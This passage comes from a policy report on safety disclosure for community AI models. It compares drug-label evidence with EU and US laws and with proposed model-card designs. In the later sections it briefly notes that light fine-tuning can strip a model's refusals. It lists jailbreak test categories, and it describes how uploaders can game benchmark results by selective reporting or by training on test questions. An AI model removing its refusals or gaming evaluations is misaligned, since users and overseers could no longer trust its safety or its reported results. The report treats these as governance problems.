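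Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025), in *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, tested the effect of leaving out numbers for benefits and risks. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three documents about mifepristone, a drug used for abortion and miscarriage: the company's leaflet of several pages, a leaflet in the FDA's proposed format, or the FDA-format leaflet with the numbers added. The final sample had 311 people.

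| Average score | Company's leaflet | FDA's one-page leaflet | One-page leaflet with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (out of 5) | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
| Questions that all three documents covered (out of 7) | 5.50 | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Questions on the size of risks and benefits (out of 3) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 2.74 |
| Help in deciding whether to take the drug (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.39 |

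The result in the third row is unsurprising, because only one document was designed to give those numbers. The second row is more informative because it covers facts that were in all three documents, and people who read the version with numbers also answered about one more of those questions correctly. The benefit did not depend on education. All the participants were paid volunteers making a hypothetical choice, so the trial cannot show what patients would do.

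Readers of the version with numbers also rated the drug as safer and more effective. Unfavorable numbers can have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which people became less interested in a drug when mock advertisements gave prominent figures for its severe side effects.

The leaflet is still a proposal. The FDA tried to require patient labels in 1980, but the Reagan administration withdrew the rule, according to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*. HHS, the FDA's parent department, listed the new rule in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) as a long-term action with a target date of July 2026. That date passed without a final rule, but in August 2026 HHS moved the rule to the final stage of rulemaking, according to Craven (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

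### Removing outdated warnings

A warning can stay on a label after the evidence has changed. In 2003, the FDA put boxed warnings on hormone drugs for menopause after a large trial found more strokes, breast cancer and other harms among women who took them. The women in the trial were 63 on average, well past the usual age of menopause, but the warnings applied to users of all ages.

In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the warnings from more than 20 products. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), officials pointed to studies suggesting few risks for women who start treatment before age 60. Eglovitch's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (2025) reports that the announcement followed the recommendation of an expert panel the agency convened in July. Some doctors supported the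 change, while others thought the process was flawed.

At the FDA's request, 29 companies submitted new labels, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*. The FDA has approved the first six, which no longer have boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. It had decided to keep the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that contain only oestrogen and act on the whole body.

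An outdated warning can do harm if it keeps people from a useful drug. From 2009 to 2016, varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, had a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects. The FDA removed the warning after a trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in these effects. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* found that use of the drug fell by 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The study raises the concern that lower use may have harmed public health.

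Model cards rarely go through any such review, so an outdated warning copied from a base model's card can stay on a derivative's card for years. If the card identified the model version and test behind the warning, readers could at least tell how old the evidence was and repeat the test.

### Which features had measured effects

Five features of drug labels could plausibly make warnings work: prominence, numbers with a comparison, brevity, approved text and an expert who reads them on the patient's behalf. The evidence is strongest for numbers with a comparison, which have improved understanding in randomised trials. In one trial, more people also chose the better drug, though the choice was hypothetical.

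In the mifepristone trial, people found the FDA's one-page leaflet easier to read than the company's longer one, but they knew no more after reading it. Likewise, users would probably prefer a short model card with no test results to a longer card, but learn no more from it about the model's safety.

The effect of a warning's prominence is hard to judge because a new boxed warning usually comes with news coverage, advisories and letters to doctors. The antidepressant studies measure the combined effect of all of these. Bindel and Seifert cite evidence that doctors often do not follow boxed warnings. Doctors also see these warnings often, since 626 drugs carry one.

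No study appears to have isolated the effect of approval, since every US prescription drug label has approved text, leaving no unapproved labels for comparison. Approval does give readers a reason to trust a number, because someone with access to the trial data has checked it. A site could get some of this benefit for a community model by rerunning a standard test itself.

Doctors clearly act on some warnings, which protects patients who never read a label. But Dusetzina found that most doctors did not know the specific recommendations, and the antidepressant case suggests that many responded to the general alarm instead. For a community model, the closest equivalent to a doctor is the developer who builds a product with it, but that developer has no licence to lose and no professional duty to the product's users. A hobbyist who downloads a model for private use has no intermediary.

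## What current laws require of people who upload models

Most people who upload a community model have no legal duty to publish anything about its safety. The laws with the heaviest penalties apply to developers who train large models, and the EU's rules for people who modify a model exclude nearly all fine-tuning. California's training-data law is the main exception, because its wording covers individuals and sets no minimum size. None of these laws requires an ordinary uploader to run a safety test.

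| Rule | Who must comply | What they must publish or supply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, including people who modify one very heavily | Public summary of training data, copyright policy and, unless the model is exempt as open source, two sets of documentation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
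| California SB 53 | Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report on each new model; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for the large developers only |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public | Twelve kinds of information about the training data | None in the law itself |
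| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework and incident reports | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US health-software rule | Developers of certified health-record software that supply predictive tools | 31 facts about each tool, for the tool's users | Loss of certification |

### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. A provider is a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for a fee. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's first upload to a public repository as placing it on the market. The uploader is the provider, not the site,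 and providers outside the EU have the same duties.

The act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That can include models a company gives away, but may not include an experiment a hobbyist shares.

The European Commission's *Article 53* currently gives providers four duties. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the act in July 2026, did not change them.

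| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies to exempt open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems | No |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody in particular | Yes |
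| A summary of the content used for training | The public | Yes |

Only the summary has to be public, so a developer could comply with Article 53 and leave its Hugging Face card blank, as long as it sent the documentation to companies building on the model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the first two duties. Much of the form follows an annex to the act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the annex lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The form also has a line for any earlier models the model depends on, and marks which entries are for authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. Developers who sign the code agree to keep the form up to date but do not have to publish it.

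The Commission issued a template for the public summary in July 2025. Providers use it to disclose the main public datasets, licensed data, the websites that supplied the most text, data from users, and synthetic data. A provider who generated synthetic data with another general-purpose model on the market should name that model, which is one of the facts users of derivatives most often lack. The template does not cover safety results.

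### The open-source exemption

A provider of an open model can skip both sets of documentation if the model meets three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence for research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.
- The provider does not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Optional paid support is acceptable, but hosting the model only on the provider's own website with advertisements is not.
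- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The third condition overlaps with what a good model card contains. Under the European Commission's guidelines, usage information must at least cover the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, in enough detail for people to use and modify the model. So a provider who publishes nothing about limitations could lose the exemption. But the guidelines do not require providers to test for limitations, and a general sentence about them might be enough.

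The licence condition also limits the terms developers can use to prevent misuse. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A developer who writes a broad acceptable use policy into the licence could lose the exemption.

Many uploaders could not claim the open-source exemption because they never chose a licence. Stalnaker and colleagues, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Licences are more common on popular models. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85% of the 500 most downloaded models, and 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence.

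### When a model counts as general-purpose

The act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, without setting a numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines add two indicative criteria: the model's training used more than 10²³ operations, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Classifiers, which include many of the older models still popular on Hugging Face, do not meet the second criterion. A model that meets both can still fall outside the definition if it does only one task, such as transcribing speech.

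For most language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first section's example was an open chat model with 8 billion parameters that someone fine-tuned on 100 million tokens of programming text. If the base model saw 15 trillion tokens, its training took

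6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is about seven times the threshold, so the base model's developer is probably a provider under Article 53. Small models can also qualify if they are trained on enough data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens is above the threshold, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens is below it.

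The Commission took the training hours for two of its eight examples from model cards. One of them, a language model with a billion parameters, used 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 1B lists the same number of hours, along with 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. With those last two figures, the formula above yields about 6.6 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. The guidelines allow either method and call for estimates accurate within 30%, but here the two results differ tenfold. Meta made the model by shrinking a larger one and training it on larger models' output, which may explain part of the gap.

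Few models are near the threshold. As of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might exceed that number, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The count has certainly grown since, but Hugging Face has more than three million models.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

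Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, the limit is

7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The fine-tuning took far less:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

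That is 1/50,000 of the limit. To reach it, the uploader would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens instead of 100 million. Training an adapter takes somewhat less compute than the formula gives, and compressing a model usually requires little or no training, so these uploads are even further below the limit.

If the uploader cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². In the example, this substitute limit is a seventh of the usual one, but the fine-tuning compute is still almost 7,000 times below it. For a base model with systemic risk, the substitute limit is a third of 10²⁵.

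Merges are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, the estimate of a merged model's cumulative compute includes the compute behind all the combined weights. But the one-third test is based on the compute used for the modification, and averaging two sets of weights takes almost none. Training on another model's answers also adds little, because the compute that went into the other model does not count.

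The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will not create any provider duties. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that compute is not the only possible trigger, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

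A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals, so compute is a poor guide to the change that matters most to users of derivatives. For a base model without systemic risk, losing refusals might not count as a significant change under the Commission's test, because the model's capabilities stay the same and it only refuses less.

If a fine-tuner crossed the limit, their duties as the new provider would cover only the modification. They would have to document their changes and summarise the new training data. This information would be useful on any derivative's model card, but the rule requires it from almost nobody who makes derivatives.

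### Duties that depend on use

Other parts of the AI Act apply to AI systems, meaning products and services that people use, rather than to models. If the example's uploader puts the coding model behind a public chat page, users must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that these rules can apply to Spaces, the demonstration apps that Hugging Face hosts alongside models. The rules also cover systems released under an open-source licence.

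The requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, include detailed technical documentation and data governance. The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to 2027 and 2028. They will apply to the company that sells the screening software, even if it built the software on a hobbyist's model. The company will need to know how the model behaves, but the hobbyist will have no duty to help it find out.

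According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus also banned certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They matter for image models because people share many fine-tuned versions made to depict particular people or sexual content. The bans cover a ready-to-use app more clearly than a file of weights. Even where a ban applies, it does not require the uploader to publish anything on a model card.

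### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

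The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models were covered and to have drafted the necessary documentation. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, so a company that cannot get documentation from a provider can report it.

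The most prominent cases concern the behaviour of advanced AI agents rather than documentation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic.

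*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. With so few people and such large cases, the unit is unlikely to spend much time on community uploads, even those the rules cover.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. The example's base model used about 1/140 of that amount. When covered developers release a new model, they must publish its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact them. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and say how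 much outside evaluators were involved. For the few models it covers, the law therefore requires several of the safety-relevant facts that community cards lack, including a contact.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. Like California's law, it covers only large developers of frontier models, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law applies to a person who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model.

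California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, is much broader. It covers any person, company or public agency that makes or "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for use by the public, paid or free. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs. The law has no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users, and has few exemptions, for areas such as security, aircraft and national defence.

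AB 2013, read literally, covers the example's uploader if Californians can use the model. The uploader would have to post a summary of the fine-tuning datasets, including their sources or owners, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The uploader would also have to disclose whether they used synthetic data. Most fine-tuners could provide this information without running any tests, although someone who took a dataset from the site may not know who wrote the text.

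The law's reach is uncertain for two reasons. It refers to a generative AI "system or service", and a court could decide that a file of weights is neither until someone builds an app around it. It also requires developers to post the information on their own websites, which many hobbyists don't have. A Hugging Face model card would be the obvious substitute, but the law does not mention one.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Nobody appears to have measured whether AB 2013 has changed what uploaders write about their data.

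### The US rule on health software

The most detailed US disclosure rule for AI models applies to hospital software. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool they provide with it, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The facts include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the patients in the training data, steps taken to make it fair, and its measured performance. If nobody has validated the tool on outside data, the software must show that outside validation results are unavailable.

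The rule sets conditions for certifying health records software. Software companies want certification because hospitals need certified records systems to take part fully in some federal payment programmes. The rule does not apply to someone who uploads a medical model to Hugging Face, but a certified developer that built that model into its product would have to get the 31 facts by asking the uploader or testing the model.

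In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the list, which it called a "model card" requirement, as part of a wider reduction in rules for health software. The original rule had applied for less than a year.

### Hugging Face's own rules

Hugging Face restricts what people may upload but does not require them to explain it, so an uploader can leave a model card's risk section blank without breaking the site's rules. Its content policy bans malware, sexual material involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, among other things. Visitors can report a model, and staff can remove it or limit access. The site also scans files for malicious code and displays warnings.

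The site's software does enforce one documentation rule. A Space will not run unless its card contains certain settings, and 99.5% of Spaces have a card, compared with 66.4% of models. An automatic check at upload can evidently make cards almost universal. However, the required settings only control how the site runs the app, so the rule does not affect what publishers disclose about safety.

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, advises developers on whether the act covers them and how to comply. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to TechCrunch, so a new owner may soon decide whether the site should require more of people who upload models.

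### The first count of AI Act mentions

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs that the AI Act had affected what people write on Hugging Face. They collected the cards, discussions and change records of all public models, datasets and Spaces created up to 2 September 2026, one month after fines became possible. They searched about 4.2 million cards, one million discussions and more than 70 million change records for the act's name, its number (2024/1689) and the abbreviation "AIA".

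Two people independently labelled all 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them. More than half of the matches were false alarms or not in English. "AIA" alone produced 1,400 of these, mostly because "aia" is the code for Arosi, a language of Solomon Islands, and because garbled characters can resemble "aia".

| | Models | Datasets | Spaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards that mention the act | 1,012 | 211 | 171 | 1,394 |
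| Of these, statements about compliance or responsibility | 955 (94%) | 116 (55%) | 57 (33%) | 1,128 (81%) |

About one model card in 2,000 mentions the act. Nearly all of these mentions are short statements that the model complies, that someone else is responsible for compliance, or that the model belongs in a certain legal category. On one card, for example, the publisher tells users in the EU that "their use of this model is subject to applicable EU regulations". The researchers found that this new boilerplate seldom explains how the publisher complied, so readers cannot check it.

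Only nine cards claimed that the act, or part of it, did not apply. One publisher gave as its reason that a model was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. It attributed this threshold to the act, but the threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Most mentions of the act on Spaces were in tools for checking compliance or in reference material.

These mentions may come from a small number of publishers. The act's official number appeared in 470 of the matching model cards but in only 30 matching cards for datasets and Spaces. One or two publishers pasting the same sentence into hundreds of cards could produce that pattern. The researchers did not check how many cards came from the same owner.

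They found 41 relevant discussion threads. Sixteen concerned compliance or responsibility, and 15 alleged a violation. Ten of those 15 came from a single user, whom others reported as spam in three threads. Owners hid two of the ten. Four of the other five complaints were about licences or copyright, and the fifth was about a model's ethics. None of the complaints described in the paper concerned a missing safety test.

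In one thread, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said they had withdrawn the models partly to prepare for the AI Act. A disclosure requirement can lead a developer to remove an old model instead of documenting it, though copies and derivatives may remain online.

Changes recorded in repositories were just as sparse. Of 132 that mentioned the act, 40 were to models, and 36 of those concerned statements about compliance or responsibility.

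### What the count can show

Mentioning the EU AI Act in a model card does not prove that the model complies. A developer could also comply without mentioning it there, for example by publishing the required training-data summary without naming the act, or by posting the summary on a company website. The search missed cards in EU languages it did not cover and models that users must request access to. Some developers may restrict access because of the act, so the study could have missed some of those who responded most strongly to it.

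The count also came early. Fines had been possible for only a month, and models released before August 2025 had another year to comply.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap between what publishers upload and what they document, and call for immediate action, including automatic checks by Hugging Face. Their data do not show how large the gap is, because Article 53 does not apply to most of the two million models with cards. A fine-tuned model far below the Commission's limit, for example, needs no compliance statement. A better test would list the models on the site trained with more than 10²³ operations and check whether each has a training-data summary, a copyright policy and the usage information that the exemption requires.

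Other comparisons between Hugging Face and the act have a similar problem. Mamirov and colleagues based their scoring of model documentation partly on Annex IV, which lists the documentation required for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models. A study by Kapitsaki, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, compared 11,682 popular dataset cards with the rules on data for high-risk systems. It found that 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. These figures are useful for measuring what is missing, but they do not show how many uploaders broke the law, because those rules bind the makers of high-risk systems and do not yet apply.

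### Whether duties on large developers reach derivatives

The law requires little of people who make derivatives, so their cards may benefit most from what base-model developers have to publish. If a developer has to summarise its training data, everyone who compresses or fine-tunes the model can copy the summary or link to it. They can do the same with the limitations that an open-source provider must publish to keep its exemption.

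The more detailed documentation goes to authorities and to companies that build AI systems, so a hobbyist who only makes a derivative model may never see it. Providers of exempt open models, which are the easiest to modify, do not have to prepare it. Model cards also tend to get shorter with each generation of derivatives, so information published with the original model may be missing from later cards.

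Uploaders who copy a base model's card for a fine-tuned model can also copy the base developer's statements about testing or compliance that don't apply to the new model. No published study appears to have traced whether compliance statements or required summaries pass from base models to their derivatives.

Licences can apply some rules further downstream than model cards do. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most downloaded models had custom licences that restrict use, as Llama's do. DeepSeek's distilled models, built on other companies' base models, come with both an MIT licence and the base model's terms. But if a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts restrictions separately, the licence's broad permissions tend to override them. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could find only by following a link.

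Even a licence that binds the fine-tuner normally controls how people use the model and does not require anyone to report how its behaviour has changed. The base developer's duties cover the original model, and the company that builds a product is responsible for that product. The person who fine-tuned the model usually has no duty to tell either of them how fine-tuning affected its refusals.

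## Which card formats and rules resist generic text

Current law requires little of most uploaders, so sharing sites or lawmakers could still choose almost any disclosure rule for them. Evidence from cards, company reports and drug labels suggests that people write generic text when a rule names a broad topic, such as risks, and more useful text when it names a particular fact. Several card designs are meant to apply this idea. Some are already used for real models, but no published study appears to have tested whether any of them leads users to safer choices.

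### Five tests for a disclosure item

A disclosure item is a single field or question on a card, such as the base model's name or the score on a safety test. An item is more likely to resist boilerplate if it passes five tests:

1. Someone could show that the answer is false. A reader can rerun a safety test, but no result could contradict "may generate harmful content". Most statements about compliance with the AI Act fail this test.
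2. The answer differs between models. "Makes mistakes" is true of every model, just as nausea is on a great many drug labels.
3. An honest uploader can answer at little cost. Most environmental sections on Hugging Face in 2022 came from automatic tools, whereas doctors largely ignored FDA advice that meant extra work.
4. A person or a program uses the answer. Nearly every Space has a card because Hugging Face needs the settings in it to run the app.
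5. Others can detect an answer that someone copied unchanged. Most cards with real risk content repeat another card's text, and readers cannot tell which of those warnings still apply.

Few items pass all five. A safety score can be checked and differs between models, but someone has to run the test, and the score should be reported as a range because it varies between runs. The base model's name takes almost no effort to report but doesn't show how the new model behaves.

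The table applies the tests to five designs.

| Design | Can be shown false | Differs between models | Cheap for the uploader | Used | Copying detectable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fields for test results | Yes, if the settings are public | Yes | Only once someone has run the test | Yes | Only for verified results | Live since February 2026; no known user trial |
| Safety card template | Some items | Some items | No | Not yet | Some items | Proposed only |
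| Risk cards | Yes, for the examples in them | No | Yes | Possibly | No, since reuse is the purpose | Proposed, with a starter set |
| AI bill of materials | Some items | Some items | Yes | By software | No | Generated at scale; no known user trial |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Technical proposals; no known user trial |

### Test results in machine-readable fields

In February 2026 Hugging Face gave test results a standard place on its site. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that the publisher of a benchmark (a standard test) can register it, and the site then collects every reported score and displays a ranking. The site also keeps a history of changes, which makes submissions transparent, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

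An uploader reports a result in a small file that must give the benchmark, the task within it and the score. The date, the source and notes on the set-up are optional, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. Anyone else can propose a score for the model, which appears on the model's page with a "community" badge. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard testing program. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes how software can retrieve each score and its verification status, so a company could automatically reject models without a verified result.

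These fields could hold safety results, but three features limit their use for that purpose:

- In March 2026 the site had 11 official benchmarks. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* sorts them into maths, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, with no category for safety.
- Rankings show only base models by default, so they hide the derivatives whose safety is least documented. The benchmark's maintainers can change this setting.
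- An uploader who disputes someone else's score can close the proposal, which removes the score from the page.

The power to remove scores matters more for safety than for other subjects, because outsiders do much of the safety testing. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Developers were the only source for about 15% of results on agent benchmarks, but 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The site could still let uploaders dispute a score but leave a visible note that an outside result existed.

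Optional fields also tend to stay empty. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the same collection, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with published results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

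Missing settings make it hard to say which of two conflicting scores is right. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test. The coalition, a group of researchers who work on the reporting of AI tests, offers software that flags such conflicts before anyone posts a score. But most scores have no second score to compare with. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

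An uploader could game these fields by publishing only favourable scores or by training the model on the test questions, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the feature will not stop this. Verification shows that a test ran and produced the score, but not that the uploader chose a demanding test.

Reuel and colleagues also built a site that shows the collected results as technical details for researchers and as plain sentences for policymakers. One such sentence is that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The team interviewed 12 potential users, who mostly reacted positively, but a systematic usability study is still to come.

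### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open models, and some of its items do well on the five tests. The uploader ticks boxes to show how other models influenced this one, for example by writing its training text or scoring its answers, and names those models. The part on harmful requests has separate lines for plain requests, rephrased ones, role-play, escalation over several turns and attempts to bypass safeguards, with space for the number of requests, the judge and the date. For malicious code, the uploader can answer that the model resists, is vulnerable or hasn't been tested.

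A notice at the end limits the safety findings to one release and warns that they do not automatically apply to derivatives. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. They may refer to the base model's card but not copy it verbatim, and they must repeat the safety tests after a significant change. The ban on copying goes too far for someone who only converts a model to another file format, since the original card would still be accurate.

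Chae and colleagues also drafted a new version of the Apache 2.0 licence to go with the card. It requires anyone who distributes a derivative to state prominently in the model card that they changed the model. This would give the disclosure of at least one safety-relevant fact some legal force, although distributors could comply without describing the change.

The template also allows boilerplate. The warning about derivatives is true of every open model, and so is the tick-box statement that "no technical mechanism exists to enforce usage constraints". An uploader could tick such boxes without having run the model. The template has more than 100 boxes, but benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. A lone uploader could therefore fill in much of the form without reporting any test results.

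Chae and colleagues recognise that long disclosures often fail and that developers may disclose selectively. They reply that model cards have more expert readers than consumer labels do, and they recommend outside audits and checks by the platform. Crisan and colleagues' interviews with analysts suggest that expertise may help less than Chae and colleagues expect.

### Risk cards

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes documenting risks separately from models. Each risk card names and describes one risk, cites evidence or a realistic scenario, and places the risk in existing lists of AI harms. It also identifies who could be harmed, what has to happen before the harm occurs, and some prompts that have led a real model to produce harmful text. Anyone may add or edit a card.

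They chose this format because many models share the same risks, but the harm each risk can cause depends on how the model is used. False statements could do serious harm in a service that answers questions about politics, but much less in a tool for writing fiction. They also recommend that the examples not identify the model that produced them, because models change quickly.

A risk card therefore fails the second test by design, because it is the same whichever model a user is considering. Rao points out that covering one model would take many risk cards, and that the format discourages documenting particular models. An uploader could abuse the format by linking to 30 risk cards without testing the model for any of the risks they describe.

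Risk cards could still shorten model cards by moving general explanations elsewhere, as SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested for company reports. A shared card could explain how scammers use chatbots and supply 20 test requests. The model card would then need only a link and a result, such as "fulfilled 13 of 20". Derczynski and colleagues published a starter set of cards, but apparently no one has tested whether people choose or use models differently after reading the cards.

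### Bills of materials and cryptographic proof

An AI bill of materials takes the uploader almost no effort because software compiles it from the model's page. A company that keeps these inventories could quickly find which of its products contain a faulty base model. But the inventories are a poor basis for a rule that counts filled fields. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, nearly every inventory had a description, but almost all the descriptions were filler.

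The tool's completeness score has the same weakness. For each category, it calculates

Category score = (fields present / total fields) × weight

The weights add up to 100, and the tool deducts a penalty if many important fields are missing. The lowest scores that Erfan and colleagues found in each category are:

| Category | Weight | Lowest share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
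| Information about the inventory and the model's purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Model's identity and licence | 20 | 71.5% | 14.3 |
| Model card content | 30 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Links | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 49.1 |

A 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6, which is the lowest score in the sample. So a model with almost nothing on its card still gets nearly half marks, mostly for information that the software fills in automatically. If a platform set a minimum score, uploaders could reach it by adding filler to the empty fields.

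Cryptographic methods instead help readers judge whether to believe what the uploader reports. They usually start with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a test report that includes the hash applies only to that exact file. A digital signature then shows who issued the report. Some processors can also run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what ran there, which makes results harder for the computer's owner to fake.

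Erfan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. AIBoMGen produces a signed inventory during training, with fingerprints of the model and its data. Laminator uses protected hardware to certify facts on a card. Atlas adds a public log of the model's history, and AICert ties the training settings and datasets to the resulting model.

If someone compressed a model and copied its certified card, the fingerprint would no longer match, so these systems pass the copying test better than any other design. But they are the hardest for uploaders to use, since some need special hardware and others must run during training. An uploader could still report selectively, by running ten certified tests and publishing the best one, or certify training on a dataset with a misleading name.

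### Hygiene grades and trans-fat labels

Researchers dispute whether restaurant hygiene grades prevent illness. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades that restaurants displayed in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

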